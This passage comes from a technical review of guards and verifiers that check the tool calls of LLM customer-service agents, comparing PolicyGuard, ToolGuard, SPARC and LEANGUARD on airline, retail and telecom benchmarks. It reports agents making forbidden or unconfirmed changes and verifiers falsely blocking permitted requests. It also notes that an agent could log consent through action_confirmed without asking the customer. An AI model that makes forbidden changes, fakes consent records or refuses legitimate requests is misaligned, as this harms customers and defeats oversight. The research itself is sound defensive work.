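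Other rules run as written but enforce the wrong condition. The telecom policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before it sends a payment request. The generated rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations that had succeeded without a gate, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests. Such a replay takes few resources and could catch a badly wrong gate before anyone deploys it.

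SASY found an error that affects customers with more than one booking. In task 43, a customer asks to cancel a basic-economy reservation after the agent has looked up both that reservation and her business-class one. Nine of ten machine translations of the policy allowed the cancellation because one of the reservations in the conversation was business class. In the earlier example, such a rule would let the agent cancel H7K2QD because M4T9XB is a business ticket. The gate sketched above avoids this error by looking up the reservation named in the call.

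An overly broad rule can be harder to notice. The airline policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket but allows changing the cabin, and the same tool makes both changes. The rule in *NOMOS* blocked that tool for every basic-economy ticket, and an audit of blocked calls found that the rule had wrongly refused four cabin upgrades. Such a mistake can make a task impossible, because sometimes the right solution is to upgrade the ticket and then change the flights.

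The rules that Yu and colleagues had written by hand to measure violations contained the same mistake. When they replayed both sets of rules over the original airline conversations, the hand-written rules flagged all 228 calls that the generated rules refused, including those refused wrongly. Agreement between two sets of rules is therefore weak evidence of precision if both are based on the same interpretation of the policy.

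### After the block

GPT-4o mini failed airline task 39 in all five attempts. It kept making calls that were blocked and never found a plan that the policy allowed.

With GPT-5.2, adding the gates lowered success on three tasks where a gate fired. Reddy and colleagues had chosen the gates using GPT-4o mini and kept them unchanged for the stronger model. They suggest that gates tuned on one model may block too much on another. Success also fell on a few other tasks where no gate fired, which they attribute to normal variation between runs.

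*NOMOS* shows how far violations can fall while most failures remain. Yu and colleagues tested their gate with Gemma 4 26B and Llama 3.3 70B as agents. The gate checks data and looks for confirmation in the customer's messages, so it covers more than the gates of Reddy and colleagues.

| Agent and domain | Forbidden write calls | Failed runs | Successful runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, airline | 234 of 353 → 3 of 116 | 152 → 131 of 250 | 17 → 0 |
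| Llama, airline | 359 of 413 → 2 of 28 | 193 → 133 of 250 | 11 → 0 |
| Gemma, retail | 188 of 611 → 40 of 582 | 217 → 227 of 456 | 52 → 11 |

For Gemma on the airline tasks, the gate removed 99% of the violations but only 14% of the failures. The drop in failures could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the gain in success runs from −1.2 to +18.0 points. The improvement was clearer for repeated attempts. For example, pass^3 rose from 23.0% to 37.0%.

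The violation counts depend on how one reads the confirmation rule. The figures in the table are based on requiring a separate yes for each change. If one yes can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the share of Gemma's airline write calls that break a rule falls from 66.3% to 36.8% without the gate and stays at 2.6% with it.

Llama's 46.8% success rate with the gate gives little evidence that the model went on to make the changes customers were entitled to. It made only 28 write calls in 250 conversations, so at least 89 of its 117 successes involved no write call. An agent that never made a write call could reach 48% by handling every refusal task correctly. Most of Llama's original write calls did break a rule, so the gate had good reason to block many of them.

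In retail, the number of write calls barely changed, so inaction can't explain the drop in violations. The task success rate didn't improve, but the number of successful runs with a violation fell from 52 to 11. Most of the 52 involved a second change made under a single user confirmation. Under the looser reading of the confirmation rule, the initial count was only about 24.

Nearly all of the remaining violations came from gaps in the generated rules. The three in the airline domain were wrong baggage charges. Of the 40 in retail, 21 broke rules the compiler had never encoded, about where refunds may go and about exchanging an item for itself. Another 14 lacked confirmation, mostly because the confirmation rule didn't cover the tool for changing a customer's address, and 5 lacked an order lookup. The true number of violations is probably higher, since neither the gate nor the hand-written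 checker covers the whole policy.

### Where gates add nothing

Reddy and colleagues also tested gates in two settings where they expected no benefit. The first was retail, where the tools enforce many of the rules themselves, so the gates mostly duplicated existing checks. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 40 of 64 attempts to 37 with the gates, a difference that could easily be chance. An error in the gates' code largely explains the small loss, because it blocked some corrected calls that the tools would have accepted.

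The gates didn't improve final-state scores in this control, but retail may still have violations left to catch. For instance, the retail tools can't check for consent, and in *NOMOS* the confirmation rule accounted for 84% of the blocked retail calls.

The other control was the basic multi-turn set in BFCL. A gate that checked calls against the tools' schemas fired in none of the 200 tasks, so the difference in success rate (52.5% without the gate, 51.0% with it) must be noise. The agents' main errors were calls that were out of order or didn't fit the current state, and bad calls generally returned an error message.

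Reddy and colleagues set five conditions for a benchmark that can show the effect of such gates, and by their account both controls fail the second:

- Agents act through structured tool calls, so code can read the arguments.
- Tools are permissive, so a forbidden write call runs without an error.
- Code can decide whether a call is allowed from its arguments and the current data.
- The benchmark scores the final state, so it detects the damage from a forbidden call.
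- The tasks actually lead agents to break the rules.

The researchers looked for a second independent benchmark that meets all five requirements and found none. WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, came closest after they wrote a policy for it. But its users are cooperative, and only one of the five gates fired in a trial. That gate caught the agent skipping a step, rather than breaking a rule under pressure from a user.

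The 18% gain therefore comes from a setting that suits gates unusually well. A company whose tools already enforce its rules should expect a smaller gain, while a company with permissive tools and many customers who ask for forbidden refunds could see a larger one.

### An agent whose errors code could check

In *LatticeMind*, Vegh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that prepares simulations based on density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method for predicting the properties of materials. Checks removed every failure in the test. A typical job has several linked stages. For example, one stage might calculate and save a crystal's electron density, and the next might use it to work out which energy levels the electrons can occupy. The second stage's input file has to point to the file that the first stage saved.

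The agent first writes a workflow contract, which lists the stages, the files that each stage must read or produce, and the links between them. After the agent writes the input files, a validator written in ordinary code checks them against the contract and the simulation program's rules. If a check fails, the component that wrote the file receives the specific error and can try again up to three times. The simulation runs only if the files pass.

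Vegh and colleagues tested different configurations on 23 jobs, three times each, using GPT-5.4 mini:

| Configuration | Runs that passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0 of 69 | 0% |
| With the simulation program's documentation | 1 of 69 | 1.4% |
| With the workflow contract | 40 of 69 | 58.0% |
| With the validator but no repairs | 55 of 69 | 79.7% |
| With repairs | 69 of 69 | 100% |

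Vegh and colleagues call this reliability. A run passed only if it produced the expected files and its results met the preset checks, including numerical values within a set tolerance. If the validator rejected a job, the run counted as a failure, even if the job was bad.

This makes the rise from 40 to 55 puzzling. Vegh and colleagues say that the validator only rejects jobs at this step, and a rejection can't turn a failure into a pass. But the validator also replaces known alternative field names with the ones the simulation program accepts, which probably explains the rise by correcting some files. In the main benchmark, this cleaning raised the share of inputs with a valid format from 37.9% to 84.1%. Some of the rise from 40 to 55 could also be variation between runs.

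The increase from 1.4% to 58.0% overstates the contract's effect. The first two configurations use the language model alone, while the third is the complete agent without its validator and repairs, so it also includes the components that choose settings and build the input files. The complete agent still passed 60 of 69 runs with only the contract removed, but passed 40 with the validator removed, which also disables the repairs. The validator and repairs together therefore eliminated all 29 failures that occurred without them, while the airline gates eliminated 31 of 176.

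Code could catch nearly every error here because a job's correctness depended mostly on fields, file paths and links between stages. The validator can check that a field exists, that its value has the right type, and that the second stage uses the density saved by the first. These checks don't require judging whether a customer agreed to something or told the truth about why she wants to cancel.

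Errors were also easier to notice than in the airline tasks. Without the validator, 44 of the 69 runs completed and 40 passed, so only about four of the 29 failures completed but failed the checks. Errors were easier to repair too, because every job had a correct version for the agent to find, whereas a forbidden cancellation often has none and the agent has to refuse it.

Vegh and colleagues also tested an agent that repaired its files only after a simulation had failed. It passed 49 of 69 runs and used about twice as many tokens (units of text) per successful run as the complete agent. Its repair step ran after 14 failures and fixed 5. These results favour early checks, but this agent also worked without a contract, so the difference may not be due to timing alone.

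On the full benchmark, the complete agent passed all 44 jobs with each of three models, and 13 of the 132 runs needed a repair. The perfect score is less surprising because the same team wrote the validator and the benchmark, and both check the links between stages. The validator also doesn't establish whether a calculation is physically sound. A job can pass every file check with a numerical grid that is too coarse or an approximation that doesn't suit the material, so researchers still have to test both.

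## Verifiers that read the conversation

The validator for the simulation jobs could find everything it needed in the job's own files, but a validation layer can check consent to a booking only by reading the conversation. In practice, this means adding a second language model, which can also make mistakes.

### What a guard loses by ignoring the conversation

Kang and colleagues calculate how much accuracy a guard gives up if it sees only the call. Let A be the proposed write call and H everything that came before it, including the conversation and earlier lookups. Let Y be 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(H, A) be the probability that it complies, given both. A call-only guard produces a score g(A) between 0 and 1, and its error is (Y − g(A))². For any one history, the expected error is:

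p(1 − p) + (p − g)²

The guard can't affect the first term. It minimises the second by setting g to the average of p over all the histories that lead to the same call. What remains of the second term is the variance of p around that average, so the lowest possible error is:

E[p(H,A)(1 − p(H,A))] + E[Var(p(H,A) | A)]

An ideal verifier that sees the whole history has only the first term. The second term comes from ignoring the history, and it is zero only if p is the same for every history that leads to the same call.

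Suppose an agent sends the same `book_reservation` call in 100 conversations. In 80, the customer has approved the full details, and in the other 20, the customer has only asked about the price. Everything else is in order, so p is 1 in the 80 conversations and 0 in the 20, and the first term is zero. The best call-only score is 0.8, with an average error of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, all of it from the second term. If the guard has to answer yes or no, it is wrong 20 times if it allows every booking and 80 times if it blocks them all.

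Real customers write less clearly. If p is 0.9 when the customer appears to say yes and 0.1 otherwise, the first term is 0.09 and the second is about 0.10. Reading the conversation then removes about half of the error, and the rest comes from ambiguity in what the customer wrote.

The same reasoning applies to a guard that does its own lookups, if A includes the data from those lookups. The guard can look up the booking date to check whether the 24-hour rule applies, but the airline's database has no record of whether the customer consented. A company could add a confirmation button that stores the customer's consent, and ordinary code could then check that record.

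### PolicyGuard and ToolGuard

Kang and colleagues' verifier, PolicyGuard, is a language model that checks each write call before it runs. Read calls go through unchecked. Before deployment, another model reads the policy and writes a checklist for each write tool. The booking checklist requires, among other things, that the agent searched for flights, offered travel insurance, and got a clear yes after listing all the details.

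Suppose the agent finds a flight and proposes a booking call without mentioning insurance or asking for confirmation. The program holds the call and sends it to the verifier with the full policy, the checklist and the conversation, including tool results. The verifier marks each checklist item as met or not met, then decides whether to pass or block the call. The checklist is advisory, so the verifier can pass a call with an unmet item if the policy doesn't require that item in this situation. Here the verifier blocks the call and writes one to three sentences telling the agent to offer insurance and ask for confirmation. The agent receives them as an error message and continues the conversation.

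The verifier is instructed to trust facts only if a tool result confirms them, but to accept what the customer says about her own choices. In the main experiments, the verifier and the agent were the same model, so a stronger verifier couldn't make up for a weaker agent.

ToolGuard, the IBM system that *Near-Miss* used to analyse finished conversations, can also block calls as they happen. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes how it turns a policy into Python code. A language model first assigns each passage of the policy to the tools it governs, with examples of requests that comply and requests that don't. A second step turns these examples into tests, and a model writes guard code and revises it until it passes them or the attempts run out.

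On 61 tests that the researchers wrote by hand, the guard code generated by the best model passed 82% on average across the tools when people had assigned the passages, and 75% when a model had. The guards failed more often on tests where they should have allowed the call.

ToolGuard's generated examples of violations include a cancellation without the customer's confirmation, which a guard can detect only if it sees the conversation. According to Kang and colleagues, the guards don't receive the conversation. *PolicyGuide*, a later paper from the same group, describes ToolGuard as able to use conversation history. The guards in the experiments below did not have that history.

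### The airline results

Kang and colleagues tested both systems on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, with four attempts per task. The first three numerical columns count tasks that the agent solved in all four attempts.

| Agent | Guard | pass^4 | Refusal tasks (of 24) | Change tasks (of 26) | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | none | 0.46 | 18 | 5 | 64.0% |
| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 0.52 | 21 | 5 | 57.5% |
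| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 0.58 | 24 | 5 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 0.72 | 23 | 13 | 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 0.58 | 24 | 5 | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 0.78 | 24 | 15 | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 0.48 | 18 | 6 | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 0.44 | 19 | 3 | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 0.60 | 24 | 6 | 69.5% |

With PolicyGuard, all three agents handled every refusal task correctly in all four attempts, so every task that still failed at least once required the agent to make a change: 21 tasks for GPT 5.4, 11 for Sonnet and 20 for Gemini.

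The effect is smaller when measured by single attempts. GPT 5.4 failed 72 of its 200 attempts without a guard and 58 with PolicyGuard, a reduction of 19%. The fixed airline gates achieved a similar 18% reduction with GPT-4o mini, though the agents differ too much for a direct comparison. Sonnet's failures fell from 37 to 31, and Gemini's rose from 60 to 61. Gemini's pass^4 still improved because its successes became more concentrated in the same tasks.

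*PolicyGuide*'s figures for the same setup show that nearly all of GPT 5.4's 14 fewer failures were on refusal tasks, where failures fell from 13 to 0. Failures on change tasks fell only from 59 to 58.

PolicyGuard can delay a bad call until the agent fixes it, but it can't choose the right flight or remind the agent of a request the agent never acted on. Faulty references may explain some of the 21 remaining tasks, but not all. Sonnet with PolicyGuard solved 15 change tasks in every attempt, while GPT 5.4 solved only 5, so at least 10 of the 21 are solvable.

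The gain on refusals is unlikely to be due to chance. With PolicyGuard, the three agents together gained 13 refusal tasks that they solved in all four attempts, and lost none. On change tasks they gained 7 and lost 5, which could easily be noise. A combined test of all tasks gives p = 0.003, though this may be slightly too low because the same 50 tasks are counted three times, once for each agent.

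A weaker agent, GPT 5.4 mini with the same model as its verifier, showed a similar pattern. Its pass^4 rose from 0.20 to 0.36, a gain of eight tasks, seven of which were refusals. ToolGuard raised pass^4 to 0.32, but with it the agent did not solve any change task four times in a row.

### What the verifier needs to see

To test whether the conversation matters, Kang and colleagues removed parts of the verifier's input. These are GPT 5.4's results on the change tasks:

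| What the verifier receives besides the call | Change tasks, success per attempt |
|---|---|
| No verifier | 43.3% |
| Policy and earlier tool calls, no conversation | 0% |
| Policy and conversation | 26.0% |
| Checklist and conversation, no policy text | 28.8% |
| Policy, checklist and conversation | 44.2% |

Without the conversation, all 104 attempts at change tasks failed. Kang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the conversation, not from having a second model. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the verifier has to treat any step it has no evidence for as missing, including the customer's agreement when it doesn't have her replies. The result shows that this verifier needs the conversation, but a guard that checked only the rules it had evidence for would block far less.

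In the third row, even a verifier with the full policy and full conversation cut success on the change tasks from 43% to 26%. Adding the checklist brought success back to the level without a verifier. So access to the conversation is not enough, at least for GPT 5.4, because the model also has to identify correctly which rules apply to the call.

Another control tested whether the agent simply benefited from a second look. The agent reviewed each of its own write calls with the same policy and checklist, but without a separate verifier. Its pass^4 rose from 0.46 to 0.50, compared with 0.58 for PolicyGuard. The number of tasks it solved in all four attempts rose from 18 to 20 for refusal tasks and stayed at 5 for change tasks. Two extra tasks are too few to show that self-checking works, but the comparison suggests that a separate verifier helps more. Kang and colleagues ran this control with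 only one model and one form of self-check.

### Blocked calls and skipped lookups

With every agent, PolicyGuard blocked a smaller share of write calls than ToolGuard did. The last column below shows what share of write calls in change tasks ran without a required lookup.

| Agent | Guard | Write calls blocked | Calls that ran without a required lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | none | – | 33.8% |
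| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 73.9% | 38.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 44.1% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | – | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 78.5% | 35.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 37.1% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | – | 18.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 71.1% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 57.8% | 15.9% |

Most of PolicyGuard's blocks occurred in tasks that required a change. For GPT 5.4, 95 of the 109 blocks were in change tasks and 14 were in refusal tasks. The 95 blocks are not necessarily mistakes, since even the right booking needs the customer's confirmation, but blocking didn't raise the success rate in change tasks.

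In refusal tasks, PolicyGuard blocked 35 of the 37 write calls that the three agents proposed, and ToolGuard blocked 19 of 34. Kang and colleagues classified these calls by task type and did not check each one, so the figures only approximate recall.

Kang and colleagues call the last column a near-miss rate, though it also counts skipped lookups in failed tasks, which the earlier definition of a near miss excludes. They suggest that ToolGuard's short error messages lead agents to change the arguments and retry without doing the lookup. The rate also depends on how many write calls ran, and that number dropped with ToolGuard. Sonnet's fell from 168 without a guard to 59, so the number of calls that lacked a lookup fell slightly, from roughly 25 to 21, even though the rate more than doubled. For the other two agents, the number of calls that lacked a lookup fell by more than half.

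ToolGuard also did its own lookups, by a rough estimate 7 to 9 per conversation, and these don't appear in the agent's record. A call counted as lacking a lookup may therefore have passed a check against the correct data.

PolicyGuard improved results most for Sonnet and modestly for the other two models. More than a quarter of GPT 5.4's write calls in change tasks still ran without a required lookup, although the verifier had instructions to check for missing lookups.

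### Wrong verdicts

Kang and colleagues read the conversations behind the two write calls that PolicyGuard passed in refusal tasks, and both calls were errors. In one, Sonnet said a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference. In the other, Gemini said a flight was available on the date the customer wanted. The verifier accepted both statements without a tool result to support them. The tools rejected the calls, one because the card's balance was too low and the other because the flight didn't exist, so no data changed and the tasks still succeeded. With more permissive tools, these errors could have done damage. A simple lookup in code would catch both.

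False blocks did more harm in the cases examined. In task 17, the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and Gemini's verifier blocked the call because the reply was not the single word "yes". Gemini solved this task in all four attempts without a guard but only once with PolicyGuard. In task 24, the customer had already declined insurance, but the verifier required a second, formal offer with the price and benefits. The number of successful attempts fell from four to two.

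An agent can succeed even when the verifier blocks many of its calls. In task 20, the verifier blocked nine calls, some for good reasons and some for trivial ones, and Gemini succeeded in all four attempts, compared with three without a guard.

The checklist caused some of these problems. Kang and colleagues compared it with the policy and found that it covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, 8 partly and 1 not at all. The missing rule forbids changing the cabin after the customer has flown part of the trip. The checklist also allowed some customers three free bags when the policy allows four, and turned some descriptive statements into things the agent must say. Most of these errors make the verifier stricter.

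PolicyGuard's extra model calls also added an average of 13 seconds per task with GPT 5.4, 19 with Sonnet and 45 with Gemini. Using GPT 5.4 mini as the verifier for GPT 5.4 nearly eliminated the delay but lowered pass^4 from 0.58 to 0.52.

### Retail and telecom

PolicyGuard made almost no difference in the other two domains. With GPT 5.4, pass^4 rose from 0.596 to 0.605 in retail and from 0.193 to 0.202 in telecom, an increase of one task out of 114 in each domain.

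Retail refusals had little room for improvement because GPT 5.4 already handled six of the seven tasks correctly in every attempt. The retail tools also enforce many of the rules themselves. PolicyGuard may still have prevented calls made without consent that don't show in the final state, but Kang and colleagues don't report violations or skipped lookups for retail.

In telecom, an agent can skip a diagnostic step or give the customer a wrong instruction without making any write call, so the verifier never runs. *PolicyGuide* also relabels the telecom tasks as 43 refusals and 71 changes, replacing the implausible split of 88 and 26. Under these labels, PolicyGuard raised the number of refusal tasks solved in all four attempts from 19 to 21 and lowered the number of change tasks solved in all four from 3 to 2. Of the 91 tasks that still failed at least once, 69 required a change and 22 were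 refusals, so the remaining failures include refusals, unlike in the airline domain.

### Ordinary requests in TACT-Bench

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for PolicyGuard. The benchmark mainly concerns manipulative customers, but includes 207 ordinary retail tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy allows. These are 23 handwritten tasks with nine sets of customer details each, so they are less varied than the number suggests. Six agents attempted them with no guard, with a version of ToolGuard and with a version of PolicyGuard.

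| Agent | Success, no guard | Success, ToolGuard | Success, PolicyGuard | Write calls blocked, ToolGuard | Write calls blocked, PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.0% | 93.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% | 38.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88.4% | 91.8% | 82.6% | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.2% | 98.6% | 88.4% | 5.4% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.5% | 93.8% | 85.0% | 0% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.6% | 98.6% | 88.9% | 0% | 20.3% |
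| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.5% | 97.5% | 86.5% | 0% | 20.8% |

PolicyGuard lowered success for every agent, and the average failure rate rose from 7.3% to 14.1%. With ToolGuard, the average failure rate fell from 7.3% to 4.4%. Some of ToolGuard's gain must be noise, because success rose by two points for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini even though ToolGuard blocked none of their calls. Success rose more for the first three agents, some of whose calls ToolGuard did block.

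The block rates of 18% to 38% cover all the write calls that agents proposed in these tasks, including some that were wrong. Hashemi Rad and colleagues compared PolicyGuard's blocked calls with the actions each task authorised, across all six agents:

| Call that PolicyGuard blocked | Number |
|---|---|
| Not authorised for the task | 52 |
| Authorised, and allowed later in the conversation | 175 |
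| Authorised, but never allowed | 147 |

Many calls in the second group may have been premature, for example because the agent had not yet asked for confirmation. PolicyGuard's precision was 61% if all of those blocks were justified and 14% if none were. The 147 calls in the last group came from 101 conversations, 100 of which failed. By contrast, every ToolGuard block stopped a call that the task didn't authorise.

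In one conversation, PolicyGuard permanently blocked a correct refund call. The company had already approved a refund that let the customer keep the item, and the approval was in her profile. Under the policy, that approval means someone has reviewed the claim. The agent read the approval, repeated the details to the customer and got an explicit yes. PolicyGuard recognized the approval but blocked the refund three times because it found no separate proof of the review. The agent then transferred the customer to a human, and the task failed. This resembles the airline case in which the verifier required a second insurance offer.

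The most important difference between the two studies is probably the ToolGuard code. Kang and colleagues used guard code written by a language model, and it blocked more than 70% of write calls. Hashemi Rad and colleagues wrote the rules by hand. Before the experiment, they also checked the rules against each task's correct solution, and the rules blocked none of the authorised calls. The low rate of false blocks is therefore stronger evidence about carefully tested code on known tasks than about automatically generated guards or unfamiliar requests.

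The tasks also favour different systems. PolicyGuard's airline gain came almost entirely from refusals, and the ordinary TACT-Bench tasks contain no refusals. The airline change tasks are a fairer comparison, and PolicyGuard made no real difference on them. On the TACT-Bench tasks, the agents already succeeded 93% of the time and used a forbidden tool in only about 3% of conversations, so a verifier had little to fix and could interrupt many correct calls. Many of the sensitive actions also depend on an approval stored in the customer's profile, which code can check without reading the conversation.

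The checklist could also have contributed. Hashemi Rad and colleagues wrote their own, and with Claude Opus 4.8, the share of blocked calls was 18.4% with the checklist and 7.5% without it. In the airline experiment, the checklist raised the share for Claude Sonnet, from 13.7% to 37.1%, and for Gemini, but lowered it for GPT 5.4, so a checklist's effect may depend on the model.

Scoring in TACT-Bench is also stricter. An agent that hands an ordinary request to a human fails the task, even if the data ends up correct. A company might accept a few more handovers in return for fewer forbidden changes, but customers with valid requests would have to wait.

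### SPARC's combination of rules and judges

Unlike PolicyGuard, IBM's SPARC can check read calls as well as write calls. Developers can run only the form checks, add the language-model judges, or check only units and formats. In an example from the documentation page, *SPARC*, the user asks for an email to team@company.com and the agent's call contains teams@company.com. The address has a valid form, so a verifier can catch the extra letter only by comparing the call with the conversation.

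Wright and colleagues tested SPARC on the original τ-bench airline tasks. They used the form checks and two judges, one for invented values and one for unmet conditions. If SPARC rejected a call, the agent received the reason and a suggested correction.

| Agent | Success per attempt, without → with SPARC | pass^4, without → with SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.0% → 48.5% | 0.26 → 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini, checked by GPT-4o | 17.5% → 18.5% | 0.02 → 0.08 |
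| Mistral Large, up to 60 steps | 12.0% → 13.0% | 0 → 0.04 |

The documentation lists a 300% improvement in GPT-4o mini's pass^4, which is an increase from one task to four. The scores imply four attempts per task, so GPT-4o's improvement in single attempts amounts to three more successes in 200, or about 3% fewer failures. Mistral Large gained more from a longer conversation limit. Without SPARC, raising the limit from 35 steps to 60 increased its success rate from 8% to 12%.

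Neither the paper nor the documentation reports an ablation of the separate layers, so we cannot tell how much of this small gain came from the judges and how much from the form checks.

SPARC did much better at recognising bad calls in isolation. On 1,500 requests from BFCL's single-turn tests, each paired with a correct and an incorrect call, it classified 88% of the calls correctly. In those tests the error is in the call itself, but in the airline tasks a well-formed call with values from the conversation can still break the policy, and an agent can fail without making any bad call.

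Judges like SPARC's can also reject values that are correct but not visible in the text they receive. *Judges Follow the Reference* found this in all seven judges it tested. Such a value may come from an earlier tool result, a default, or a date converted to another format. All four judges in one example rejected a correct vehicle ID that the agent had taken from an earlier lookup they could not see. When the input stated the expected value and the reason for it, judges accepted values they had previously rejected. A developer could therefore reduce false blocks by giving the judge the source of each value along with the call.

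## Rules over the session history and breaches spread over several calls

The judges that rejected a correct vehicle ID had no access to the lookup that returned it. A layer that keeps its own log of the session has that access, and can also enforce rules about earlier events, which the current data often doesn't show. It can check only the earlier events that its log contains, and it can catch a breach spread over several calls only if somebody has written a rule that covers those calls together.

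### Looked up before, at most once, still confirmed

The airline policy requires a lookup before a cancellation. The retail policy allows one exchange per order. Consent works differently again, because the customer's yes has to come first and must still apply when the call runs. *LEANGUARD* expresses such rules with three operators from temporal logic, which deals with the order of events:

- ONCE p: some earlier event satisfied p.
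- PREVIOUS p: the preceding relevant event satisfied p.
- p SINCE q: some earlier event satisfied q, and p has held ever since.

"Looked up before" is a ONCE rule, and "at most once" is the negation of one. "Still confirmed" needs SINCE. A simplified rule for cancelling booking b could be:

ONCE (agent read b) ∧ [(yes not withdrawn or used) SINCE (customer agreed to cancel b)]

Each operator can have a time limit and a scope, such as one customer or one booking. If the agent has read only M4T9XB, one of the two Denver bookings, a rule that accepts any earlier lookup lets it cancel the other, H7K2QD, while a rule scoped to the booking blocks the cancellation.

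The guard ties each confirmation to the exact action, its arguments and the version of the data that the customer saw. If the booking changes after the customer agrees, the agent has to ask again. The guard also logs each write call before running it, so the agent can't send a second exchange request if the first times out and its outcome is unknown.

### The admission rule and its proof

A policy in this system contains three kinds of rule. A permit says that a class of actions is open to the agent, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid rules an action out. The guard allows a call if at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no applicable forbid holds, and none of the checks produced an error:

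allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ ¬f₂ ∧ …) ∧ no error

Here p, r and f are the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to the call. Each can use the call, the current data and the log.

The last condition covers missing data. Suppose a rule allows a cancellation only if no part of the trip has been flown, and the field that records this is empty. If the code reads the empty field as "flown = false", the rule passes and the cancellation goes through. The guard instead treats the empty field as an error and blocks the call.

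The Lean proof shows that, for every possible history, the program's decision matches the meaning of the rules in temporal logic. So the agent can't make a change the rules deny, as long as the guard receives correct data and every call that matters passes through it. The proof checker runs when developers build the policy, so it doesn't delay live calls.

The proof therefore rules out bugs in the evaluator, but it can't show that the rules express what the company wants. Yu and colleagues found a generated telecom rule that blocked payment requests exactly when a bill was overdue, and that rule could have passed the same proof. The guard's τ²-bench policies have 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean, which a language model drafted and people corrected by hand.

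The proof also does not cover how a conversation is turned into a record of consent. In the experiments, a separate model call stood in for a confirmation screen and judged what the customer had agreed to.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces similar rules. One retail rule lets the agent read an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email and that customer owns the order. If the model proposes a call that breaks a rule, Agent-C makes it generate another. Every run with Agent-C followed all the encoded rules, compared with 93% of retail runs and 70% of airline runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without it.

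That result is less informative about consent. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, that records the customer's approval in the log. The tool only writes the record, so an agent could call it without asking the customer, and the run would still count as fully compliant.

When a log has gaps, rules can flag harmless runs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked published agent logs against general rules such as "a risky action needs an earlier approval". The logs rarely record approvals, so in effect the rules flagged risky types of action, and they fired on 29.3% of harmless runs.

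### Why the guard stopped so many calls

Without *LEANGUARD*, at least 33 calls that broke its rules ran and changed data. No such calls ran with the guard on, but it stopped 1,702 calls by the five Qwen models on the 278 τ²-bench tasks, about fifty times the 33 that changed data without it.

| Category | Stopped by the guard | Proposed without the guard | Of these, ran and changed data |
|---|---|---|---|
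| Invalid call (unknown tool, bad argument) | 551 | 312 | 0 |
| Wrong state of the record | 157 | 36 | 14 |
| Missing or misplaced earlier event | 411 | 187 | 17 |
| No authority or no consent | 572 | 13 | 0 |
| Prohibited by the policy | 313 | 40 | 3 |

A call can fall into several categories. The 1,702 also include 72 technical faults in the code that connects the guard to the benchmark.

The first column covers two sets of runs, one in which the guard gave reasons and one in which it didn't, while the other columns cover a single set. The agents also repeated blocked calls. The 1,702 calls covered 1,146 distinct actions, counting each set of runs separately. An agent whose forbidden call succeeds has less reason to send it again.

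Many of the stopped calls would have done nothing anyway. Of the 551 invalid calls, 534 used a tool that the agent has no permission for. Nearly all of these came from telecom agents trying to operate the customer's phone themselves. Without the guard, none of the 312 invalid calls ran. Most of the 187 calls with a missing earlier event also changed no data, because they only read a record or failed. Some of those reads may still matter, for instance if an agent opens an account before checking who is asking.

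Another 164 calls broke only two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's policy. The count of 33 leaves those rules out.

The largest uncertainty concerns consent. The guard stopped 338 write calls because the customer hadn't confirmed them. The unguarded conversations contain no confirmation records, so the replay couldn't test them for consent, and the 33 calls were all counted for other reasons. The true number of forbidden changes without the guard could be much higher.

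Violations that the replay can detect occurred in 2.0% of conversations without a guard, 1.6% with ToolSafe, which uses a language model to judge calls, and 2.6% with Progent, which restricts what each tool may do. Neither guard's difference from the unguarded rate was statistically significant. The rate for *LEANGUARD* is 0% by construction, because the same rules are used to block calls and to count violations.

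### Task success and the retail loss

The guard with explanations did not significantly change average task success (72.7% without it, 70.9% with it). A large gain was unlikely because, apart from missing consent, only 28 of the 1,390 unguarded conversations contained a forbidden change. Preventing all of them could have fixed at most 2% of the conversations.

Success fell by 7.9 points in retail but rose by about 2.5 points in both airline and telecom, a difference the average does not show. In a separate test of one model with four attempts per task, retail success fell from 86.9% to 75.0%. One of the two over-strict rules allows only one modification per retail order. It contributed to 158 of the stopped calls and may explain part of the drop in retail.

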